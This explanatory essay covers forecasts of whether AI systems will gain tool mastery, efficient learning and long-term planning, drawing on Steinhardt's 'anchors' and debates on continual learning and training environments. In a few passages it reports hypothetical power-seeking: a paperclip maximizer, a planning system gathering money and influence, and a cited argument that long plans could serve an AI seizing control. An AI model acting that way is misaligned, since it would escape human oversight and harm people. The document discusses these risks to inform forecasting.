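# Tool use, efficient learning and long-term planning as future abilities of AI systems

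## Three human abilities used to predict future AI

Most adults can use tools, learn efficiently and plan for the long term, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems have so far done these things only in part. People can pick up unfamiliar software and use it for work, learn a good deal of a subject by reading a textbook once, and work towards a degree or a new business for months or years. AI forecasters are interested in these abilities because each would widen the range of work that a machine could do without help.

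The grouping comes from Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, a blog post of January 18, Steinhardt (2022) asked how to predict systems that do not exist yet. One suggestion was to look for things that humans are good at and current ML systems are bad at. The post lists mastery of external tools, such as calculators, search engines, software and programming; very efficient learning, such as reading a textbook once to learn a new subject; and long-term planning, such as achieving goals over months. Steinhardt wrote that models far enough in the future "will presumably have these sorts of capabilities", but that nobody knew how rapidly they would appear.

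### The human anchor and its companions

Steinhardt uses "anchor" to mean a reference class, a group of things broadly like future AI systems from which a forecaster can draw predictions. The most obvious is the "current ML anchor", which consists of today's systems. The forecaster extends a trend measured in them. Steinhardt thought this was a good starting point, but that it had already missed abilities no earlier trend had suggested. The "human anchor" fills part of that gap. The forecaster lists what people can do and machines cannot, and expects machines to gain some of those abilities.

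The post's title refers to a further anchor, the "optimization anchor", in which the forecaster imagines a system that perfectly maximizes its objective and asks what it would do. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. The same reasoning also supports less extreme predictions. For example, training that rewards a model for likely text does not specifically reward true text, so one should expect the model to repeat popular errors.

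The anchors lead to different predictions about the same ability. For planning, extending the trend in early 2022 would have suggested longer and more coherent passages of text. The human anchor suggests a system that one day runs a project for six months. The optimization anchor adds that such a system might gather money, information and influence along the way, since these help with almost any goal. Steinhardt wanted all these perspectives used together, and criticized the optimization anchor for ignoring most of what researchers know about real neural networks, such as the fact that they often generalize in "natural" ways.

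### How a model learns and acts

A modern language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. The model receives a piece of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size. The program repeats these steps over enormous quantities of text.

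After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* compares such a model to a static database, good at producing patterns like those in its training data but poor at adapting to anything else.

That comparison leaves out the model's context window, the text and other data that it can take into account at one time. If a user puts a few worked examples of a new task into the window, the model often does the next example correctly, though none of its weights have changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model loses what it learned this way once the examples leave the window. Continual learning would mean that a model keeps learning after release and retains what it learns without losing earlier abilities, as people do all the time without noticing.

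People also seem to need far less material to learn. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post on the AI blog Second Thoughts, rates current models as much less sample-efficient than people, meaning that they learn much less from the same amount of data or experience.

Besides predicting text, models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Scoring is easiest for checkable tasks, whose results a program can score quickly and reliably. For example, a sum has a known answer, and code either passes its tests or fails them. Whether a business strategy was wise is much harder to score, and it may take a year to find out.

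A model by itself turns an input into an output. Developers run it as an agent by putting it in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and runs the loop. Scaffolds make it harder to judge what a model itself can do. In 2026 Google reported that a few dozen subagents, agents that each take a share of the work, had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, by Google's own account, and that the run relied on a scaffold. An outsider cannot tell from such a report how much of the result came from the model and how much from the people who prepared the run.

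### A test for each ability, and where systems stood in 2022

Steinhardt's examples are short, and "mastery" or "planning" can mean almost anything, so it helps to define each ability by a test whose result two sceptics could agree on.

**Tool mastery** is the ability to choose, operate and combine external tools, including unfamiliar ones. To test it, an evaluator could give the system a computer with an accounting program released after the system's training ended, the program's manual, and a job that also requires a web search and a spreadsheet. Nobody would demonstrate the program or write special software to connect it. The evaluator would then compare the system with a competent office worker who is equally new to the program. The program must be unfamiliar because a system that has practised calling one calculator many thousands of times in training has only learned to use that calculator.

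In January 2022 the best-known language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. It produced text but did not operate any tools. A month before Steinhardt's post, OpenAI had described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained specifically to use one tool, a text-only browser for searching and reading web pages. Even a year later, the survey *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) credited AI systems with "the potential to be equally adept in tool use as humans". The survey opens with the human talent for making and using tools, so it has the same starting point as the human anchor.

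**Learning from one exposure** is gaining usable knowledge or skill from a single reading or demonstration. To test this, the system reads a textbook once, on a subject that its training data did not cover, and then takes an exam of new problems that can't be solved just by finding the right sentence in the book. Its results are compared with those of students who have also read the book only once, which is a fair comparison because few of them would do very well. Repeating the exam a month later, with the book no longer in the context window, would test whether the learning lasts.

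GPT-3 could not have taken in a whole textbook at once, because its context window held only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is a few pages. Its in-context learning worked for small patterns, such as the format of a question or the direction of a translation. Systems that learned by acting were further from human efficiency. In a 2020 article on the World Economic Forum's site, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum contrasted people, who learn by trial and error in "just a handful of trials", with reinforcement learning systems that needed millions or billions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, saw a difference in kind as well as in quantity. Davis described vision programs that learned from millions of pictures connected only by their labels, and language programs that learned from text with no grounding in the real world. A student can relate a chemistry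 textbook to physical experience, such as boiling water or smelling vinegar.

**Long-term goal pursuit** is working towards one goal over months and revising the plan as results come in. A suitable test sets a goal that can't be reached in a week or by steps written down in advance, and then leaves the system to work without help. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and later head of Microsoft AI, proposed one such test, in which the system must turn $100,000 of seed money into $1,000,000 of profit. The essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, on the blog Second Thoughts, uses this test to list what such a task demands, such as picking a good and distinctive idea and deciding when to keep to the plan and when to change it. One success would be weak evidence, because it could be luck. The system would have to succeed repeatedly, or explain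 its changes of plan in a way that matched the events.

In 2022, AI systems showed almost no long-term planning that researchers could measure. GPT-3 stopped after writing a passage and kept no goals between sessions. DeepMind's AlphaStar played whole matches of the strategy game StarCraft, but it had learned only that game. Researchers now track long-term planning mainly by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI is predicted to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

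Steinhardt's list was never complete. In an interview with the company Imbue from about 2021, he said that tests of machine vision were "falling like flies" while ML systems were still not very good at mathematics or law. The abilities in the post differ from mathematics and law because a system can use them to acquire other abilities. For example, a system that can learn law from a textbook does not need its developers to train it in law.

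### Why one might expect machines to gain them

The argument starts from the fact that people have these abilities. A brain is a physical object that runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so no law of nature prevents a physical system from learning a subject from a book. This shows little more than that such a system is possible. The blog Second Thoughts suggests that the brain's design probably reflects hundreds of millions of optimization decisions made by evolution, and doubts that the design of current language models contains anything close to that number. If so, the human example is little help in estimating how long engineers will take to find a comparable design.

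As Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) observes, people want AI to help them achieve business, military and political objectives, which creates incentives to build systems with the kind of world model that sophisticated planning requires. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) identifies a similar incentive in labour, since an AI that plans further ahead can take over more of the tasks that people do now. It adds that long-term planning would make AI particularly dangerous, because any plan to seize control from humanity would presumably be long and complicated.

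But incentives don't guarantee success. Governments have wanted fusion power for seventy years and still don't have it. The case for AI is stronger than demand alone would make it, because larger models have repeatedly turned out to have abilities that nobody designed. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) made this argument a week before the post on anchors. It borrowed the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "More Is Different" and used the word "emergence" for qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale.

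Some of the examples are about whole methods. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, although the idea dated from 1949. Storage had been too expensive in between. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990. Other examples are about single models. GPT-3's score on a translation test, given a few examples in its context window, rose from 5 to 25 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million weights. Its developers had not trained it to learn from examples this way. A stranger example is "grokking", which researchers found and named in small networks learning artificial problems in logic and mathematics. After 1,000 training steps, these networks got every training problem right and almost every new problem wrong. Around 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new problems began to climb steeply, and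 by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

The most striking example in Steinhardt's earlier essay, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, was arithmetic, which emerged in GPT-3 with only a thirtyfold increase in model size. From examples like this, Steinhardt estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous.

Steinhardt conceded that the list of examples probably suffered from selection and recency bias. How sudden an improvement looks also depends partly on the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently, and the test gives credit only when all five are right. The score is then *p*⁵. If *p* rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.9 over several model sizes, the score jumps from 3% to 59%. The ability is still real, but someone who had been tracking *p* would have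 been less surprised by it.

A more serious gap is that emergence shows that some abilities will appear without being designed, but not that tool use, efficient learning and long-term planning will be among them. Training on text produces an ability only if it helps to predict text. Arithmetic problems are common on the internet, along with their answers. A six-month project leaves scattered traces that omit most of the false starts, and it is far from clear that predicting them would require the ability to run the project. Reinforcement learning is another way to train these abilities, provided that someone can score the results.

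In-context learning is where emergent abilities and the list of human abilities overlap most. Steinhardt asked what would happen if an agent did most of its learning in context instead of through gradient descent. He thought this would likely happen eventually, as developers left agents running for longer and in-context learning improved. The change could be sudden, because in-context learning is faster than gradient descent. Such an agent would learn on the job, and its tool use and efficient learning would support its long-term planning.

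### Where the argument is weak

This method gives no dates. "Sufficiently far in the future" could mean 2025 or 2125, and Steinhardt's later dated forecasts use other methods. The range of six months to five years helps only once an ability has reached the nascent stage. If WebGPT counts as nascent tool use, the range for tools runs from the middle of 2022 to the end of 2026. Nobody in 2022 could have said with confidence that learning from one exposure or long-term goal pursuit had reached that stage.

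It also rests on one example, humans. In people, the same brain plans a year ahead, learns from a single reading and works out how to use a new tool. One species cannot show whether these abilities have to come together, or in which order a different kind of system would acquire them. Computer chess gives another reason for caution. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player of all time, would lose badly to the free program Stockfish, and the blog Second Thoughts asks whether this is because computers are very good at chess or because people are bad at it. If human skill is such an uneven measure of difficulty, a list of what people do well is a poor guide to what will be hard for machines.

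Another problem is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that lack them. Steinhardt raised it himself, calling such reasoning intuitively very persuasive but its track record mixed at best. Carlsmith is harsher about one common form, the claim that because humans use some capability to do a task, an AI doing the task will need that capability too. He says such claims have a "quite poor" record. Squirrels, for example, bury nuts for the winter, presumably without understanding winter. It was also unclear whether GPT-3-like systems planned at all when writing complex code, or AlphaStar when playing StarCraft, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning.

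This is a good objection to using the human anchor to predict how a future system will work inside, but it has less force against predicting what the system will accomplish. Steinhardt's examples are mostly about accomplishments, such as learning a subject or reaching a goal. An AI might complete a six-month project in thousands of short sessions, each starting with the AI reading notes from the last one. It would pass the test even though no person works that way. However, human-like results on these tests would not justify inferring human-like motives.

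Some readers of the post thought the worry was overstated. They argued that humans are the only known example of a system that thinks in the full sense, and that neural networks, the approach that succeeded, are loosely based on the brain. Steinhardt answered that intuitions about people already shape how anyone thinks about intelligent agents, so forecasters will give the human comparison too much weight by default and need to make a deliberate effort to consider other comparisons.

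### What a weight of 0.3 means

In a follow-up, Steinhardt gave each anchor a number for how much it should count in an average. Good forecasters usually average over several reference classes instead of trusting one. The last column shows each number as a share of the total, 10.7.

| Anchor | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Current ML | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
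| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 2% |
| Biological systems | 0.2 | 2% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 1% |

Complex systems, such as brains, ecosystems and economies, have many interacting parts that together produce behaviour none of them has alone. The optimization anchor falls under thought experiments.

A weight of 0.3 has little effect on a forecast. Suppose that current trends suggest a 20% chance that some ability will arrive within ten years, and that the human comparison suggests 90%. Averaging the two with weights of 4 and 0.3 gives (4 × 20 + 0.3 × 90) / 4.3, or about 25%, so the human anchor raises the forecast by only five points. Steinhardt presumed that machines would eventually learn from textbooks, so the anchor's 3% share should not be read as the chance that they ever will.

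The figure is low because the reference class is small. Each of the top three anchors covers a broad class, and every anchor that amounts to a single example scores far lower. If one of the top three suggests a hypothesis, and an hour's thought does not strongly rule it out, Steinhardt sees at least a 30% chance that the other two will eventually support it. He offered no such rule for hypotheses that come from looking at people. By this reasoning, the list of human abilities suggests hypotheses, which must then be checked against measured trends and knowledge of how the systems learn.

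Using one number per anchor is crude, and Steinhardt acknowledged that the weight he would actually use depends on the question. Future systems may resemble people in some respects and not in others. People are nearly all the evidence on whether a physical system can learn a subject from one reading, so 0.3 is much too low for that question, but they are hardly evidence at all on when a machine will do it. Steinhardt defended the exercise by arguing that researchers already disagreed strongly about these weights without saying so, and that listing numbers was a quick way to make the disagreement explicit.

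## The view that current methods will deliver all three

Many people who build AI systems expect current methods to produce all three abilities. They think nobody needs to discover a new way of learning first, though they don't claim that today's models already have the abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025) lists four things that drive progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do: larger base models, training in reasoning, more thinking time for each problem, and scaffolds for tasks with many steps.

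Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, says in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that AI companies are betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of different environments, will basically be AGI. An environment is a self-contained place to practise, with tools, a task and a way of scoring the result. A coding environment might be a copy of a software project with one feature missing. A thousand copies of the model can each try to write that feature.

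### How practice could produce general habits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends the plan by comparing it with the early history of language models. In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the data, though not very well. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going the same way. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. They aim for breadth and don't expect to cover every skill.

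Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had already made a similar comparison in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, where they also considered how much practice models would need. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each, working without a break. The three authors estimate that developers would need roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks for reinforcement learning to use as much computing power as the largest models of the time used to learn from text. They suggest having models rebuild existing software from detailed specifications, since a program can check whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the forecast. They doubt, though, that this training would be enough to automate all labour, and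 suspect it would produce sophisticated coders that were not necessarily good at management or at planning outside software.

Tasks as different as rebuilding an encryption program and running a business reward some of the same habits. Suppose a model attempts a long coding task a hundred times and succeeds only a few times, mostly when it tested its work halfway through and fixed what it found. Training strengthens what the model did in the successful attempts, including the testing. Because testing helps in nearly every environment, while a trick suited to one program helps only in that one, training across thousands of environments should favour the habit of testing. *ReSyn* (2026) notes that models trained on mathematics and code begin to backtrack and check their own answers, and that these behaviours correlate strongly with success. Barnett and colleagues expect long rebuilding tasks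 to teach persistence as well, because a solution that merely looks good enough will fail the check.

A small calculation shows why such habits matter for long tasks. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, the model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. If it learns to catch and repair nine mistakes out of ten, the rate of uncorrected mistakes falls to 0.1%, and it has an even chance of completing about 693 steps, ten times as many, even though it is no better at any single step. Some real mistakes are harder to catch, because a model that has misunderstood its instructions will check its work against the misunderstanding and find nothing wrong.

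If the theory is right, practising in more kinds of environment should help with unfamiliar tasks, and early results point that way. In the *ReSyn* experiments, spreading the same number of practice problems over more environments substantially improved results. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models got better at unfamiliar tool-use tasks as training environments increased from 50 to 75 and then to 85. It describes diminishing returns because the second increase helped less, but that increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 for the first. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) provides better support for diminishing returns. It draws on several such projects and concludes that the gains quickly run out unless the new environments differ from the old ones.

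### A cost that all users share

Defenders of the plan can grant the objection that models learn far too slowly. In Patel's version of their argument, models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Patel is reporting what "people optimistic about this vision" would say, and he spends much of the essay arguing against them.

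If training costs *C* and the model then serves *N* sessions, the training cost per session is *C*/*N*, so a billion dollars spread over a billion sessions is a dollar each. Medical schools can't spread the cost of teaching this way, because they must teach anatomy to every student from the beginning. On this argument, wasteful training is tolerable so long as the finished model learns well within a session, from the documents and corrections in its context window.

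Amodei thinks it is misleading to compare training to a human education. Evolution, though extremely slow, gave children's brains a structure that lets them learn quickly, while a model starts from random weights. He therefore places training between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

The argument's weak point is that users can share the cost of training only for what they have in common. No general training run can include how one firm's billing system works or which jokes one podcast host likes to keep in. The model has to learn these things within the session, so the argument depends on whether in-context learning is good enough.

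Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks developers can train that ability directly. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagined training a model in a huge number of environments where it must work out its situation, learn quickly from feedback and manage limited resources, and where a mistake can leave it much worse off. The model could then start work at the chipmaker TSMC knowing little about being an engineer there, and it would learn the job through something like a scaled-up version of in-context learning. Patel answered that a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that someone good at picking up new fields would do a pretty good job after some time to practise and talk to people, because most fields are fairly shallow.

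It is also difficult to fit enough experience into the context window. Amodei points out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. But Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Eight months would take 10 billion tokens. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience. So the window would have to be between 40 and 10,000 times longer than a million tokens, unless the model can manage without keeping all its experience there.

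### How one ability could stand in for another

A model that can't form lasting memories can take notes instead. The inability is less of a handicap if the model reads quickly, and it can read its own files at a speed closer to human recall than to human reading. The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes one such scheme. When the model finishes a task, it writes a few short memories, such as the language a company prefers, and detailed documentation of what it did and learned. The memories stay in the context window, and the documentation stays on disk until the model needs it.

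The post illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the model reserves half of it for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the memories fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can compress the notes and keep using them. At only 1,000 tokens of new memories a day, filling that half would take more than a year.

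Notes have worked only moderately well so far. To write a good one, a model must predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack and how that copy will respond to the note. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training for this by scoring how well later copies perform with the notes. Most of their tasks would be similar to the original, but some would be quite different, so that the copies also learn when to ignore a note. The proposal is an untested sketch. The paper also concedes that notes supply information but not intelligence, which would still improve only when the next model came out.

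Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In 2025 he argued that complaints about models not learning on the job were premature, because hardly anyone had given a model all the relevant context of their job in a form it could read. Lambert doesn't expect these systems to learn the way people do, but he expected them to handle such context better in 2026 and to adapt in a way that felt rapid perhaps in 2027.

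A model that learns well from manuals also needs less practice with each tool, and one that searches well needs to remember less. Using many subagents can partly make up for shallow understanding. Greenblatt describes a model that sends them to read different parts of a large codebase and report back. In an hour, the model may understand the code as well as a person would after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. To pursue a long-term goal, a model could combine manuals, search and subagents in a chain of short sessions linked by notes.

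Code is the most favourable case for this view, because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already written down. In an interview with Amodei, Patel doubted that many other jobs have such a record. Amodei replied that code at least shows the principle, since a model that reads the code into its context window gets what a person might need six months on the job to learn. That leaves open whether other jobs have anything similar to read. Earlier in the interview, though, Amodei had described how a model with full control of a computer could learn to edit Patel's videos by looking through past interviews, earlier edits and listeners' reactions, and by asking the staff questions. This seems plausible for learning a host's preferences, but less so for skills that people can't put into words. Patel compares note-taking to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner try it once and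 leave written advice for the next.

### Automating AI research first

Greenblatt thinks sample efficiency won't limit progress, mainly because AI research itself may not need much of it. A company can give a model thousands of small versions of the job, such as training a tiny language model to a given accuracy in less time. The results are easy to score, partial progress is visible (unlike in much of mathematics), and separate improvements usually add up. Greenblatt expects skill at small experiments to carry over fairly well to large ones. He thinks the most likely obstacle is judgement about the biggest experiments, which a company can run only a few times. Once AI had fully automated this research, he would expect AI that could learn any job better than people do, probably within a year.

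He also gives a reason to expect this order of events. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would equal more than 300 lifetimes. If a model learned as much from each experience as a person does, using the same amount of computation, a run of that size should make it vastly more capable than any human. Matching human sample efficiency is therefore a very demanding standard, and a model could fall well short of it and still do AI research by practising far more than any person could.

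Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) goes further, arguing that automated researchers would invent a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm, which could then learn ordinary jobs from a few months of messy data. Forethought expects an algorithm developed inside a data centre to work outside it, because learning algorithms generalize much better than the networks they train. For example, the algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, although a network that has learned chess is bad at Go. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) had already attributed a version of this reply to people who expect AI to take off within five years.

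This route does require a new way of learning, but AI systems built with current methods would find it. The requirement therefore matters less to a forecaster, since the abilities still arrive without a human breakthrough. The more serious problem is building those systems in the first place. Forethought concedes that what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to transfer to other tasks only to a fairly limited extent. If that continues, companies may have to record researchers at work or build training environments for most parts of AI research.

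Greenblatt also questions how often a failure to learn on the job holds models back. In a 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem. Greenblatt replied that year that agents couldn't match software engineers who had only three hours. Nobody learns much about a job in three hours, so the agents must have been failing for other reasons. Greenblatt blamed weak agent skills and general confusion, and thought that something other than learning limited models on most useful tasks. He allowed that a lack of learning might be the limit for the podcast work Patel had described. Amodei makes a similar point about Anthropic's coding agent, saying that its users have complaints that rank well above its lack of experience at their company.

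This was a good reply in 2025, but it gets weaker as agents improve. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As they master the tasks that don't require experience of the workplace, a growing share of the remaining work will require it.

### What would count against this view

The most direct test of this view is to train models on more and more kinds of environment while excluding some kinds from training. If the view is right, scores on the excluded kinds should keep rising. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), which favours building more environments, says that agents' performance often collapses when the rules change, for example when the same action has a different effect. If this happens just as often to models with ten times as much practice, they are learning separate skills rather than general habits.

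Spending on environments is weaker evidence. If breadth is the aim, companies should need to train models on particular programs, such as Slack, less and less. But a company might keep paying for this training even if its models generalized well, because its customers use Slack.

Patel looks for evidence against this view in work that can't be replayed, such as building a business or winning an election. If models stop improving at such work while they improve quickly at code and mathematics, practice in environments isn't transferring where it matters most. Amodei still has some doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he says he already sees substantial transfer to them. Greenblatt finds it hard to name a hard-to-check field in which models haven't improved a great deal since GPT-4. This is only modest evidence of transfer,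 because models have also learned from more and better text since then, which could account for much of the improvement. Greenblatt falls back on the argument that AI could transform the world through research and engineering alone, even if it were poor at politics. He may be right, but in that case current methods would not have delivered all three abilities in full.

Patel also suspects that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones. He bases this on Amodei's remark that models may do worse when users give them longer contexts than they had in training, but admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark was about the amount of text in the context window, not the length of a project. Better evidence would be a model that handled week-long tasks reliably but failed at month-long ones made up of similar steps.

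The substitution argument needs its own test. One could compare an agent that has worked at a company for three months and kept notes with a fresh copy that has had an hour to read the company's files. If the experienced agent did no better, its notes would not be substituting for memory.

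## The view that a new way of learning is needed first

Other researchers and commentators think practice and notes cannot make up for slow learning. In their view, tool use and long-term planning will stay limited until someone finds a more efficient way for machines to learn.

The best-known case for this view is *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), which draws on Patel's own attempts to put models to work. He reports spending probably more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten. A new employee might start no better but would improve. Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up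 small efficiencies as they practise. His editors became very good by noticing what the audience liked and what excited him, without anyone having to design exercises for each part of their job.

Models do improve within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them, its suggestions become good. This improvement is lost when a new session starts. Summaries save only part of what the model learned. After Patel worked out a difficult optimization with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the program would compress the session into a summary. The model would then often undo the optimization because the summary left out the reason for it.

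The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested simple fixes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, such as starting each session with examples of edited passages and recording the reason for an optimization in a code comment. These would probably work for anything a user recognizes at the time as worth saving, but an employee also remembers things that nobody knew would matter.

Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if progress stalled, because data on them is easy to collect. They disagreed about how much of a job consists of tasks common to other workplaces.

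### The cost of teaching skills one at a time

Patel's second argument, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, concerns the environments that AI companies buy to teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Office workers, by contrast, pick up new software as they use it. Patel argued that either models would soon learn on the job, which would make this training pointless, or they wouldn't, which would mean AGI was not imminent. He made an exception for browsers and other common tools, but not for skills specific to one company.

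Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist who had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook image classification problem and easy to train for. Patel objected that the laboratory would need one training project for macrophages as they appear on its own slides, then another for the next small task, and that the effort would exceed the benefit. A new technician needs only an explanation and some practice. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and scoring guides, and that data companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files.

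Companies' purchases are weak evidence here too, because their customers want models that can use Excel now. Patel himself expected continual learning to arrive gradually, with early versions in 2026 and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years later. The macrophage example is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on guessing what the companies believe.

### Skill that comes from practice

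Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a more general diagnosis in a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best with a student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so. That would explain how a model can do very well on a test and then disappoint at ordinary work of the same kind.

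In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, a system that masters a task scores *G*/(*P* + *E*), where *G* is how hard it is to generalize to the task from the system's earlier experience, *P* is relevant prior knowledge and *E* is experience. Suppose two systems with almost no prior knowledge reach the same standard on an unfamiliar accounting program, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but by this measure the first is about a thousand times as intelligent. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this kind of efficiency.

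An employer pays for skill and has little reason to care how a system acquired it. The definition therefore doesn't show that inefficient learners will be useless, only that they will have trouble where there is little to practise on, because they need more practice to reach the same level of skill.

### Whether larger models would learn efficiently enough

One reply is that larger models learn more from each example, so growth alone might close the gap. Patel answers with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs in 2022:

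*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is its number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other symbols are constants. The second term is the error from having too few weights, and the third is the error from having too little data. Because the formula adds these terms, making the model infinitely large would remove only the second.

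When a developer divides computing power between weights and data in the best way, the penalty for too few weights and the penalty for too little data are in the ratio β to α. With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, removing the first penalty lets the second grow by a factor of 1 + 0.28/0.34, or 1.82, with no increase in total error. The model then needs about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten and puts the human advantage at somewhere between thousands and millions.

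This is a good argument against expecting larger versions of the same design to match human efficiency during training. It applies much less to learning within the context window, which the formula doesn't describe, and not at all to how much useful work an inefficient learner can do.

Patel also has two answers to Amodei's suggestion that evolution did the slow part of human learning. The first is that a human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes, so people can't have inherited anything like a trained network, though they may have inherited good rules for learning. The second is that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas a model seems to need something similar even after training on most of the internet. The second answer is better because it compares an educated person with a model that has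 already been trained. Sutskever makes a related point that people reliably learn mathematics and programming, although neither existed for most of human evolution. This suggests that people have a better method of learning and not just useful inherited knowledge.

### Learning slowly, forgetting, and lacking new concepts

Critics often conflate three claims: that models learn too slowly, that they do not keep what they learn, and that they do not form new concepts. A system could have any one of these faults without the others, and each would affect tool use and planning differently.

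Slow learning is most harmful when a model can make few attempts. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. A six-month business project gives only one final result, so a thousand attempts in a row would take 500 years. A thousand copies of the model could work at the same time, but they would need a thousand comparable businesses, and nobody can rerun a real market to find out which decision made the difference. Tool use is easier to learn because developers can copy most software and let models practise on the copy, though the difficulty remains for a program that only one firm uses.

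Patel didn't expect slow learning to hold back everything equally. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his company's taxes from start to finish, a job that takes a manager a week and involves many websites and a lot of email. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. So even in his view, AI systems could do a good deal of tool use and plan a week's work before they could learn efficiently.

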